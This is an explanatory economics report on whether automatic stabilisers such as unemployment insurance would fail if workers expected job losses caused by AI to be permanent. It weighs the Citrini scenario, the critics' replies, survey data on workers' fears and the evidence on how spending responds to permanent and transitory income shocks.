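# How households and firms respond to AI job loss they expect to be permanent

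## Why lasting job loss might defeat economic stabilisers

When people lose income they spend less, and when enough of them spend less an economy can go into recession. If AI systems take over work that people now do for pay, some workers will lose a job or the chance of one, which economists call displacement. Workers who think the loss is permanent may behave quite differently from workers who expect to have a job again within the year. Unemployment insurance, a main defence against recession, also pays out only for a limited time, so the worry is that such defences would fail if the job losses were permanent.

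### How a recession feeds on itself

Aggregate demand is the total spending in an economy by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. One person's spending is another's income, so when some people cut their spending, others lose income and cut theirs too. If a factory lays off workers, for example, they eat out less, the restaurant lets a waiter go, and the waiter puts off buying a car. How much total spending falls depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends, or the share of a lost dollar that it cuts from its spending.

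With an MPC of 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic, layoffs that remove $100 of wages cut spending by $50. The people who lose that $50 of income cut their own spending by $25, the next group cuts theirs by $12.50, and so on, until the cuts add up to $100. With an MPC of *c*, the total is *c*/(1 − *c*) times the lost wages.

An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit rule that supports incomes when they fall, without new legislation. Unemployment benefits are one example. Income tax is another, since a household that earns less owes less. Suppose, ignoring taxes, that benefits replace half of every lost dollar. Laid-off workers who lose $100 in wages are then short only $50 and cut their spending by $25. The whole chain of spending cuts comes to about $33, two thirds less than it would be without benefits.

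That sum assumes, probably wrongly, that households treat every dollar alike, whatever they expect of the future. A transitory shock is an unexpected change in income that a household expects to fade soon, while a permanent shock is one it does not expect to reverse. Somebody who expects a new job by spring can draw on savings and live much as before, but somebody who thinks their occupation is finished cannot do so for long and has reason to cut spending at once. If the MPC out of a lasting loss is 0.8, losing $100 in wages reduces spending by $80. The $50 benefit runs out after some months, so the worker may treat it as a temporary gain and spend only half of it, or $25. Spending then falls by a net $55, more than double the $25 fall in the ordinary case.

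If everyone down the line reasoned the same way, the chain would total about $122. (A household with no savings would probably spend the whole benefit whatever it expected, which narrows the gap.) Without benefits the chain would have totalled $400, so the stabiliser still cuts the total by about 70%, and whether it "fails" depends on the standard used.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case for failure runs like this:

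1. Workers expect a job lost to AI to stay lost.
2. A lasting loss of income cuts spending far more than a temporary one.
3. Fear of the same fate makes people who still have jobs save more.
4. As demand weakens, firms go on automating and cut their other investment.
5. Households save the support that government gives them, to meet the taxes they expect later.

Therefore, automatic stabilisers fail to stop the fall in spending.

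The conclusion needs both of the first two premises. An expectation of permanent loss affects demand only if people act on it, and how strongly people react to permanent losses doesn't matter if workers expect to be back in a job soon. The belief need not be accurate, because workers who wrongly think their careers are over would cut spending just as much.

Together, though, these two premises imply only that benefits of the usual size and length make up for less of the fall than they would in an ordinary recession. The conclusion that a slump would keep deepening while the stabilisers operate also needs premise 4, about firms, because other buyers could replace the lost spending. An employer that replaces a $100,000 worker with $20,000 of AI services has $80,000 left over. If it invests the money, pays it to shareholders who spend it, or lowers its prices so that customers have more to spend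 elsewhere, aggregate demand need not fall at all.

Even then, premise 4 covers only investment, so the argument also needs the unstated premise that nothing else makes up the difference, whether that is spending by shareholders, customers with money to spare or foreign buyers, interest rate cuts by the central bank, or new support passed by the legislature. Much of the public dispute is about this premise.

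The argument holds even if workers who keep their jobs don't save more out of fear, but such saving could account for about half of the fall in spending. Suppose that 6% of workers lose their jobs and halve their spending, which reduces workers' total spending by 3%. If the other 94% cut theirs by just 3%, the fall nearly doubles.

The argument also does not require households to save the government support they receive, which economists call Ricardian behaviour after David Ricardo. If households saved every dollar of support, unemployment benefits would fail to raise demand in any recession, not just one caused by AI. The argument can therefore assume that households save some of the support, but not all of it.

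### The Citrini scenario

The best-known public version is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. The essay, which also circulated as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", came out on 22 February 2026 and is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. The firm introduced it as "a scenario, not a prediction". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of that week's market dip to the essay.

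In Citrini Research's scenario, AI improves and companies lay off white-collar staff. The displaced workers spend less, so firms that sell to them buy more AI to protect their shrinking margins, and the cycle repeats. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Its memo argues that an ordinary recession has such a brake because overbuilding leads to less construction, then to lower interest rates and then to construction again. Nothing similar slows AI purchases, on this account, because firms fund them from the wages they save. In the memo's example, a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI later spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its combined spending falls by $15 million.

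In the imagined scenario, the unemployment rate is 10.2% by June 2028 and US share prices are 38% below their peak. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

Citrini Research's scenario includes most of the five premises. White-collar workers cut spending because they have lost earning power for good; one former product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Professionals who still have jobs spend "like they might be next". High earners draw on their savings to keep spending, so the damage takes two or three quarters to show up in the statistics. Stabilisers "built for temporary job losses" pay out as if employers would soon reabsorb everyone, and federal tax receipts run 12% below projections just as more people need support. Politicians fail to agree on enough support in time, but the scenario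 does not assume that households would save that support to meet future taxes. It also adds a financial crisis, which is not among the five premises, to amplify the downturn. The crisis begins with loans to software companies and threatens the $13 trillion mortgage market.

In the memo's scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary consumer spending by 3 to 4%, and white-collar workers account for roughly 75% of that spending. But if 2% of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. For the fall to be larger, the lost jobs must belong mostly to the very best paid, as the memo suggests, or people who keep their jobs must cut back as well. Fear of job loss may therefore account for much of the fall in spending, though the basic argument doesn't require it.

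### What the critics said

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, objected that Citrini Research used no explicit model of the economy, so readers cannot tell why the economy crashes. He saw two vaguely plausible routes from a boom in service productivity to a crash, one of them through failing businesses and a financial crisis, but thought neither very likely. His objection about the model was fair in February, but in April Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, supplied a model in which automation can cause a slump by shifting income away from workers, who spend a large part of what they earn. In their model, a central bank may be able to turn the slump into a boom.

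*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, disputes the idea that nothing would limit the job losses. It argues that replacing white-collar work on this scale would take orders of magnitude more computing power than firms now use. The extra demand would push up the price of computing, and firms would stop replacing workers in tasks where a machine cost more than a person. It also argues that adoption would be slow in any case, and cites survey data showing that daily use of AI at work was holding fairly steady.

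How much the cost of AI would slow job losses is open to dispute. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agreed that computing power would run short on the scenario's timetable. But it predicted that AI that at first costs $70 for every $100 of labour it replaces would soon cost $7, and then 70 cents. Cost would then no longer slow the replacement of workers. The other $99.30 would go to firms as profit or to customers as lower prices, and Citrini Research says little about what they would do with it.

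Citadel Securities also argued from national accounting. Output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if measured output surges, at least one of them must be rising, and output cannot boom while total demand collapses. This is a valid objection to the passage in which the memo has the output of 2028 "still there" but bypassing households. But the identity holds in slumps as well as booms, so it cannot be used to predict which is coming. The memo's scenario is mostly consistent with it, since the economy grows while spending on AI is booming, and by mid-2027 real GDP has fallen for two quarters running.

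According to the same reply, a sustained fall in demand would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, negligible new investment and no limit on computing. Near-total replacement seems too strict a condition, because spending can drop long before labour is obsolete if enough people fear for their jobs. In *Good Things Are Good*, Josh Barro doubted that they would have reason to, since the vast majority still have work at 10.2% unemployment. His example is a married couple, both nurses, who keep their jobs and benefit as consumers from higher productivity. They might spend more, but they might also save in case nurses are the next to lose their jobs.

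Neil Shearing of the consultancy Capital Economics argued in *On that AI “doom loop”* (2026) that Citrini Research had confused trouble for particular industries with trouble for the whole economy. When AI wipes out a travel agent's commission, the traveller keeps that money and can spend it on something else. Shearing added that if the gains pile up as excess profits at a few technology firms, and those firms save them, demand and incomes fall across the economy and unemployment rises. This comes close to granting that the unstated premise could be true. His remedy is for governments to tax the profits and spend the proceeds, and he takes the pandemic as proof that they will act at scale when they must.

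Three of these critics rely partly on new policy. Smith wrote that if AI does crash the economy "we know how to deal with it", Citadel Securities expects democracies to change their fiscal and regulatory policy before the worst happens, and Shearing would have governments tax the excess profits. But a new tax needs a vote, whereas automatic stabilisers take effect without one. All three think the slump is unlikely, but if it came they would be counting on legislatures rather than existing rules. The pandemic is an imperfect precedent for such a response because, according to Citrini Research, governments ran huge deficits then on the understanding that the deficits would be temporary.

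### The US economy in late 2026

Demand has not fallen so far. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, and both investment and consumer spending rose, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of workers up to June and found no economy-wide displacement, but they did find a gap among 22- to 25-year-olds. Since November 2022, employment in that age group has fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest, which leaves the exposed group 19% below where it would be had it kept pace. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show nothing comparable. The study makes no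 causal claim. Some of the divergence predates generative AI, and it shrinks after controlling for education. The share of income going to pay fits the scenario better. Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest figure in a series that starts in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, pointed out that the share was 63.9% in early 2000. Much of the decline since then came before generative AI.

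## Do workers expect AI job loss to be permanent?

The argument that stabilisers would fail assumes workers believe a job lost to AI will stay lost. It is hard to find out whether they do, partly because "permanent" can mean four different things and pollsters have mostly asked about something else.

### Four meanings of "permanent"

AI job loss can be permanent in four ways, any of which can happen without the others. A job can disappear for good, or employers can stop hiring for a whole occupation. A worker's earnings can stay lower for the rest of a career, and the labour share of national income can stay lower permanently.

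If a hospital closes, its nurses' jobs do not come back, but a nurse who easily finds the same job across town has no lasting loss. An occupation can die out without layoffs if employers stop hiring into it and current workers stay until they retire. Workers can also suffer a lasting loss of earnings without being laid off. A translation agency might keep its translators but pay them 20% less because they now correct machine drafts. Their jobs and occupation survive, and the labour share does not change if pay rises enough elsewhere. The labour share can fall even when nobody loses a job and everybody's pay rises. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of output. If output then grows by 30% and pay by 10%, they receive $66 out of $130, or about 51%.

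How much a household can afford to spend depends mainly on its future earnings, so it hardly matters whether the old job returns if the new one pays as much. The labour share can also affect aggregate demand, but it does so regardless of what workers think about it. The argument therefore depends on what workers believe about their future earnings.

The sums involved differ enormously. Take a worker who earns $80,000 a year and has 20 working years left. To add up losses that fall in different years, economists convert each one to its present value, the amount that would cover it if invested today. At a 3% discount rate, losing $1 a year for 20 years has a present value of (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰)/0.03, or about $14.88. Ignoring taxes, benefits and future raises:

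| What happens to the worker | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|
| Six months without pay, then the old salary again | about $40,000 |
| A 20% pay cut until retirement | about $238,000 |
| No further earnings | about $1.19 million |

In all three cases the worker could truthfully tell a pollster that the job was gone for good.

### Earnings after past mass layoffs

Long before generative AI, layoffs reduced workers' earnings for years afterward. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to study people who had worked at a firm for at least six years and left as it cut a large part of its workforce. Five years later, comparison with similar workers who kept their jobs showed that the displaced workers still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

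Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to study US men who had held their job for at least three years before losing it in a mass layoff. Over the next 20 years, with future losses discounted at 5% a year, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $80,000, those losses come to $112,000 and $224,000. The larger loss is nearly as big as the loss from a 20% pay cut lasting until retirement.

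*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) used the same method to measure the earnings that workers lost after displacement in seven European countries. Workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much as those in Denmark and Sweden, largely because they were less likely to find work again. How long a loss lasts therefore seems to depend a good deal on the labour market where people look for new work, and not only on why their job ended.

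Recent US figures look milder for most age groups. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), which models the speed of AI adoption, includes estimates that displaced young workers earn about 95% of their old weekly pay in their next job, prime-age workers 92% and older workers 74%. These estimates leave out everyone who has not found a job. They also compare new pay with old pay, whereas Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan compared it with what workers would have been earning by then had they stayed. If the pay gaps lasted until age 67, a young worker on $80,000 would lose about $79,000 at the paper's 4% discount rate, and an older worker on the same pay would lose about $122,000, despite having far fewer years left to work.

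Unemployment benefits and the tax system were operating throughout the decades these studies cover, so these stabilisers have already been tested by lasting earnings losses. For such losses to make the stabilisers fail in the case of AI, they would have to be larger or more widespread than before, or workers would have to anticipate them more clearly than in earlier layoffs, so it is important to know what workers believe.

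### How likely workers think it is

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. Far fewer than 25,000 people answered this question, because the researchers left it out of the first wave, and until March 2026 they asked it only of workers who used AI at work.

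People who used AI at work put the chance at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Most answers were far from these averages. About 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the chance below 5%, so a minority of worried workers raises the averages.

It also looks high compared with what workers have said about job loss in general. In a New York Fed survey that Hartley and colleagues cite, US workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. At that rate, the chance over two years would be about 24%, so AI alone would account for most of the job loss that workers expected from all causes. Either workers' fear of job loss has risen steeply since 2024, or people give higher estimates when a question mentions AI.

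So far, fear of AI layoffs has exceeded the layoffs themselves. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with more and less exposure to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no statistically significant effect on job postings or on moves from work into unemployment, but this doesn't show that there was no effect. Where they predict AI use to be ten percentage points higher, their estimates rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8% and a rise of more than 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month. Because that share is only about 1.1%, an increase of up to a third is still consistent with the data.

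One alternative measure of exposure, based largely on how people actually use AI, did show a significant 11% fall in job postings. The researchers reasonably give it little weight, because firms already under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI fastest. Their postings data also end in February 2025, more than a year before the survey wave that produced the 20% figure. And employers can cut back by hiring less, without laying anyone off, as the employment gap among young workers suggests.

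Other surveys show the same worry growing. At the Boston Fed, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026), in *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they were worried about losing their job to AI. The share answering 4 or 5 rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Gallup's longer-running survey asks about technology in general. The share of US workers who feared that it could make their job obsolete rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, according to The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) put the share at 27% by September 2026, up seven points in a year. The share who think it likely that technology will eliminate their job within five years rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in February 2026, according to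 the news site LatestLY's report of Gallup's figures.

People who use AI a lot are more afraid of losing their jobs. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, perceived risk was 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of use a week, even among workers in the same broad occupation. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis found from Gallup data that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional ones to fear losing their job within five years, though good management seemed to prevent this. If using AI causes this fear, it could keep rising as adoption spreads, whether or not layoffs follow.

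### Why the surveys give such different numbers

The results range from 10% to well over half, but much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. The Boston Fed's 10% is a share of people, whereas the 20% in the survey by Hartley and colleagues is an average probability, so the two surveys could reflect the same beliefs. For example, if 50 out of 100 workers put their risk at 2%, 40 at 30% and 10 at 70%, the average is 20%, but only ten workers think they will probably lose their job, and perhaps only those ten would tell the Boston Fed that they were worried.

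Poll results also depend on whether the question asks what people fear or what they expect. Gallup gets 27% when it asks about worry and 18% when it asks what is likely, probably partly because many people worry about things they think are unlikely.

More people report fear of AI job loss when the question also covers others besides the respondent. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). Household figures can be higher than individual ones because a household may have more than one worker. If 30% of workers feared for their own job, and partners' fears were unrelated, about half of two-earner couples would include at least one worried person.

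The figure is even higher when workers are asked about their whole industry. In the Boston Fed survey, 10% of workers feared for their own job, but 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 3% feared for their own job and 65% expected cuts in their industry. These answers are compatible. If an industry is about to cut 5% of its jobs, everyone in it can correctly expect layoffs while nearly everyone correctly expects to stay. The personal figure is more useful for the argument about demand, since a household plans around its own income.

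### How long they expect the loss to last

These questions cover whether people will lose a job, but not what would happen to them afterwards. Suppose the worker on $80,000 in the earlier example now reports a 20% chance of losing the job to AI. A pollster would record the same answer whether the worker expected job loss to mean six months without pay (an expected loss of about $8,000), a 20% pay cut until retirement (about $48,000) or never earning again (about $238,000).

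We know of no survey that asks workers how long they would expect to be out of work after losing a job to AI, or what they would then earn. The premise that workers expect the loss to be permanent is therefore untested, and the evidence on it is indirect.

Some of that evidence is about layoffs of any kind. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Americans put their chance of finding another job within three months of a layoff at 46%, close to the record low. If the chance of finding a job stayed the same from month to month, the average wait would be about five months, so this pessimism is not a belief in permanent job loss.

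In *Subjective Earnings Risk*, Caplin, Gregory and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 11,000 employed Danes more detailed questions in January 2021. On average, respondents expected to be out of work for 6.8 months after a layoff and then to earn 11% less in the first year of a new job. People seem to judge such things fairly well, as the time they expected to spend out of work after leaving a job, whether they quit or were laid off, was close to what official records show. For someone earning $80,000, the months without work and the lower first-year pay would cost about $54,000 in total. If pay never caught up, the cost would be more than three times that, but the researchers asked only about the first year. They also counted any chance of still being out of work after two years as a wait of exactly 24 months, so they could not have detected a belief that one would never work again. Denmark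 is also one of the countries where displaced workers lose least, so Americans may not expect the same.

Whether a job loss seems permanent also depends on what other work people think they could do. Heß and Miano (2026), in *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, surveyed 4,506 full-time workers in Germany and compared their beliefs with employment records and expert ratings. The workers underestimated how similar other occupations were to their own and overestimated how much retraining they would need. The typical respondent also underestimated the usual wage in those occupations by about 5%. Only 32% could name even one of the ten occupations most similar to theirs. Yet most expected automation to raise their own earnings or leave them unchanged. A worker with all these beliefs would see little reason to prepare for a layoff and, if laid off, might think the job loss was more permanent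 than it was.

These beliefs can change. When Heß and Miano told some of the workers about pay or entry requirements in other occupations, those workers became somewhat more willing to look for jobs there, and the effect was still present nine months later.

Many of the workers most exposed to AI have options. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on how well equipped their workers are to change jobs. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median scores. Another 6.1 million, about 4% of all the workers covered, are both highly exposed and poorly equipped to move. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and in the German survey such workers were among those who most underestimated their alternatives. But the scores don't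 measure whether there will be jobs to move to. If AI took over work in many occupations at once, even well-equipped workers would be competing for fewer openings.

Possible competition of this kind is one reason AI job losses might seem harder to recover from than others. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) makes the related argument that people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession can usually expect to return to similar work, but AI may eliminate whole categories of jobs, leaving people with specialised skills no obvious alternative. Workers might expect permanent job loss for this reason, but the argument is not evidence that they do.

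The public seems to find permanent AI job loss plausible for the economy as a whole. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Lange and Alper, 71% of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". A British survey comes closer to testing whether workers expect the losses to be permanent. In April 2026, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked people to suppose that AI caused widespread job losses. Half of the workers thought the consequences would be worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep taking jobs before people could recover. Another 15% expected painful but temporary consequences, and 12% thought the outcome would be better than a recession because new opportunities would appear. The rest did not know.

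The same workers were calmer about their own prospects. Only 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job, and 29% thought it likely that AI would make them retrain for another career at some point in their lives. Someone who expects to retrain may well believe that their occupation will disappear, but presumably also expects to earn something in the next one. These answers fit a fear of lasting damage to the economy better than a widespread belief among workers that their own earning power is about to end.

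An experiment now under way, *AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being* (You, 2026), could offer a little evidence on whether workers expect AI job loss to be permanent. It is designed to ask 645 working Americans to imagine a 50% chance of losing some of their tasks within a year, which would cut their earnings by 40% with no set end date. Half would read that an AI system takes over the tasks, and half that another person does. The main comparison is of how satisfied the two groups are with their finances. It cannot show whether people expect AI losses to last longer, because both groups are given the same open-ended loss. However, the plan also includes an exploratory question about how recoverable the loss seems. The registry entry, last updated on 27 August 2026, listed no results and gave May 2027 as the end date.

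## How spending responds to lasting and temporary income changes

Premise 2 is that a lasting loss of income cuts spending far more than a temporary one. Economists have a standard theory of why this should happen, and decades of data on how closely households' behavior matches it.

### The permanent income hypothesis

Milton Friedman proposed in 1957 that households base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, which he called permanent income, and use savings and loans to smooth out temporary changes. In his theory, a farmer would eat about as well as before after one bad harvest, but would cut back if the land turned to desert, because the farmer's expected long-run income would then be lower.

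The textbook version of this idea gives an exact prediction. Take a household that lives forever, can save and borrow freely at an interest rate *r*, and plans to spend the same amount every year. Its income then changes unexpectedly by *e* dollars. Call the share of the change that remains after a year its persistence, *p*. Income is then off its old path by *e* this year, *ep* next year, *ep*² the year after, and so on. The present value of all these changes is

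*e* × (1 + *r*)/(1 + *r* − *p*).

To stay within its means, the household must change its spending by an amount with the same present value. If it changes spending by *s* in every year from now on, the present value is *s* × (1 + *r*)/*r*. Setting the two equal gives

*s* = *e* × *r*/(1 + *r* − *p*).

At an interest rate of 3%, a household that loses $1,000 once (*p* = 0) cuts its spending by $29 a year. It covers the rest from savings or a loan, and the $29 is roughly the interest it gives up. If the loss recurs every year forever (*p* = 1), the household cuts spending by the full $1,000. With a persistence of 0.9, it cuts spending by $231.

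### Why a small difference in persistence matters

An income loss with a persistence of 0.9 produces less than a quarter of the spending response to a permanent loss, because the denominator is the interest rate plus the share of the loss that fades each year. If the loss fades by 3% a year and the interest rate is also 3%, the response is half of what it would be if nothing faded. At a 1% interest rate, the same fading would reduce the response to a quarter.

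A household that lives forever cares a great deal about the distant future, and small differences in persistence compound over time. After 50 years, an income loss with an annual persistence of 0.97 has shrunk to about a fifth of its original size, while a permanent loss has not shrunk.

This effect is weaker for real workers because they retire and die. For example, a 45-year-old might stop work at 65 and live to 85, on a pension that does not depend on their pay. A permanent pay cut lowers this worker's earnings for 20 years, but they can spread the loss over 40 years of spending. Their spending response to a permanent cut therefore falls from 100% to 64%. The response to a one-off loss rises slightly, from 3% to 4%, because they have fewer years to spread it over.

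| Persistence | Share of the loss left after 10 years | Cut in spending, infinite life | Cut in spending, 45-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 23% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 0.97 | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 75% | 59% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Whether the loss is permanent or fades by 3% a year makes only a modest difference for the 45-year-old, since most of it will still be there at retirement. This makes premise 1 somewhat easier to satisfy, because workers need not believe that their earning power is permanently lost. If they expected the loss to halve every six or seven years (a persistence of 0.9), they would still cut spending by about half as much as if it were permanent.

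Age matters more. On the same assumptions, a 25-year-old would cut spending by 84% of a permanent income loss and a 60-year-old by only 26%, although a loss that also reduced the pension would affect the older worker more.

How long an income loss lasts can easily matter more than its initial size. If the 45-year-old earns $80,000, six months without pay costs $40,000 and reduces spending by about $1,700 a year. A 20% pay cut until retirement costs only $16,000 in the first year but reduces spending by about $10,300 a year.

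### Households that cannot borrow

A liquidity-constrained household has too little cash or credit to keep its spending steady when its income falls. If it loses $1,000 of income this month, it spends $1,000 less, whether it expects the loss to be temporary or permanent.

Such households narrow the gap between the spending responses to temporary and permanent losses. Suppose that 30% of workers are in this position and the rest behave like the 45-year-old. The average response to a temporary loss then rises from 4% to 33%, while the response to a permanent loss rises only from 64% to 75%. A permanent loss would reduce spending a little over twice as much as a temporary one, compared with about 15 times as much if all workers behaved like the 45-year-old.

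Households can also be cautious before they reach their borrowing limit. Kaplan and Violante (2010) simulated 50,000 households that start work at 25, retire at 60 and can protect themselves only by saving and borrowing. When these households could borrow as much as they were certain to repay, about 6% of a transitory shock reached their spending. When they could not borrow at all, 18% did, even though only about 7% of households were at the limit in a typical simulation. Households near the limit also cut spending when their income fell, because running down a small reserve would have left them exposed to the next shock. Most of the difference came from the young, who had not had time to save. Without borrowing, about 60% of a transitory shock reached spending at age 25, but only 7% did at 45.

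The response to permanent shocks averaged 77% in both versions. It was below 100% partly because households with savings live partly on them, so a given percentage fall in earnings reduces what they can afford by a smaller percentage. Banning borrowing did not raise the average because Kaplan and Violante kept total wealth the same in the two versions, and the young saved more when they could not borrow.

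### What American families did

Testing the theory requires records of families' income and spending over many years, and no American survey of the time had both. Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston (2008), in *Consumption Inequality and Partial Insurance*, therefore combined two surveys. One followed the same families for years but asked about little of their spending except food. The other covered all kinds of spending but did not follow families for long. They used the second survey to work out how food spending varies with total spending on nondurables (goods and services that people use up quickly), and then estimated nondurable spending for the families in the first survey from 1978 to 1992. They studied married couples who stayed together, with a husband aged 30 to 65.

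The researchers could not directly observe whether a change in a family's income was permanent, so they inferred it from the family's later income. Income tends to recover the year after a temporary fall but stay down after a permanent one. By comparing how spending moved with each pattern, they estimated a separate response to each kind of change.

A permanent 10% fall in after-tax income reduced nondurable spending by 6.4%, and a transitory 10% fall reduced it by 0.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the permanent figure is wide, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 8.3%. The averages also conceal large differences between groups:

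| Families | Share of a permanent shock that reached spending | Share of a transitory shock that reached spending |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 5% |
| No college education | 94% | 8% |
| College education | 42% | 3% |
| Poorest fifth by wealth | 85% | 29% |
| Wealthier families | 62% | 1% |

The pattern mostly fits the theory once it includes borrowing limits. Families with little wealth reacted strongly to both lasting and temporary income shocks, while other families barely reacted to temporary ones. The estimates for groups are less precise than those for the whole sample, particularly the 85% estimate, which has a standard error of 28 percentage points.

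These figures relate percentage changes in spending to percentage changes in income, so they are not quite MPCs. A family that spends 80% of its income and cuts spending by 6.4% after a 10% income loss has cut about 51 cents for each dollar lost. The figures also leave out durable goods such as cars and furniture, which people can easily put off buying. When Blundell and colleagues included durables for the poorest fifth, the response to permanent shocks rose from 85% to 103%, and to transitory shocks from 29% to 37%.

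Kaplan and Violante checked these estimates against their simulation, where they knew the true answer. The method worked well for transitory shocks but overstated the response to permanent ones, especially when households could not borrow. In that case its estimate was 93%, while the true figure was 77%. Correcting for this would lower the American estimate from 64% to between 48% and 63%, depending on how many families were close to their borrowing limits.

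Another result from the simulation suggests that spending could respond more to a truly permanent loss. Savings alone could not explain a response as low as 64% if shocks were permanent, but they could if persistence was between 0.93 and 0.97. The "permanent" shocks in the data may have been merely long-lasting. If so, and if savings are a family's main protection, a loss that never faded would reduce spending by more than the data suggest, and the simulation's 77% would be a better guide. For an average family, a fall in spending of about half to three quarters of the lost income seems a reasonable estimate.

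The theory also predicts that older workers will react less to a permanent loss, since they have fewer earning years left. The evidence for this is weak. When Kaplan and Violante split the American sample by age, the response was higher among those aged 48 to 65 (81%) than those aged 30 to 47 (57%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante (2014), in *Consumption and Labor Supply with Partial Insurance*, estimated that 39% of a permanent change in wages reached spending in the United States between 1967 and 2006. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 64% for changes in income, because a family can respond to a lower wage by working more, so its income may fall less than its wage.

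All these studies infer what people expected from what later happened to their incomes. Bonhomme and Denis (2023), in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, instead used an Italian survey that asked people how likely they thought various future incomes were. They found that these beliefs affected how people's spending responded, even for a given current income, and that ignoring them gave misleading predictions about income taxes. A permanent tax lowers both current and expected future income, whereas a temporary tax lowers only current income. This supports the argument about AI, which relies on beliefs having an effect of their own, but the method only uses beliefs about income in the next period, not over a whole career.

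### Where the protection comes from

Economists say a household has partial insurance when an income shock changes its spending by less than its income, whether or not it has an insurance policy. Savings are one source. To look for others, Blundell and colleagues repeated their analysis with different measures of income. A permanent 10% fall in after-tax family income reduced spending by 6.4%. The same fall in family earnings before taxes and benefits reduced spending by only 3.1%, and the same fall in the husband's earnings alone reduced it by 2.2%.

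One study concluded that taxes and benefits absorb about half of a permanent shock to family earnings, and that a wife's work provides further protection. Some of the protection attributed to the wife's work arises because the husband's pay is only part of family earnings, so a given percentage cut in his pay reduces the family's earnings by a smaller percentage. Help from friends and relatives made almost no difference.

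Some automatic stabilisers still help households whose income losses last. A household pays less income tax for as long as its income stays low, and some benefits for people on low incomes also continue. The argument that stabilisers are useless against lasting losses is stronger for unemployment insurance, which runs out.

Family members might be less able to protect each other from income losses caused by AI. A partner can take on more work if it is available, but a couple who are both translators could lose their incomes together. The American estimates provide little evidence on this, because Blundell and colleagues removed income changes that families with the same level of education shared in a given year. When they left those changes in, the response to permanent shocks rose from 64% to 71%. The increase is small but consistent with shared losses being harder to insure against.

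The estimates also come from losses that were usually smaller than a whole salary. A typical permanent shock in the data was between 10% and 17% of a family's annual income. A family that can absorb a third of such a loss may be unable to absorb a third of a whole salary, so the estimates are weak evidence about somebody who never works again.

### What people say they would do

The New York Fed regularly asks Americans how they would respond if their household income next year were 10% higher or lower than they expect. In December 2018, respondents said on average that they would spend or donate 17.2% of the extra income, save or invest 45.7% and use the rest to pay off debt, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Introducing the SCE Household Spending Survey* (2019). If their income were 10% lower, they said they would cover 75.4% of the loss by cutting spending, 20.1% by saving less and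 4.5% by borrowing more.

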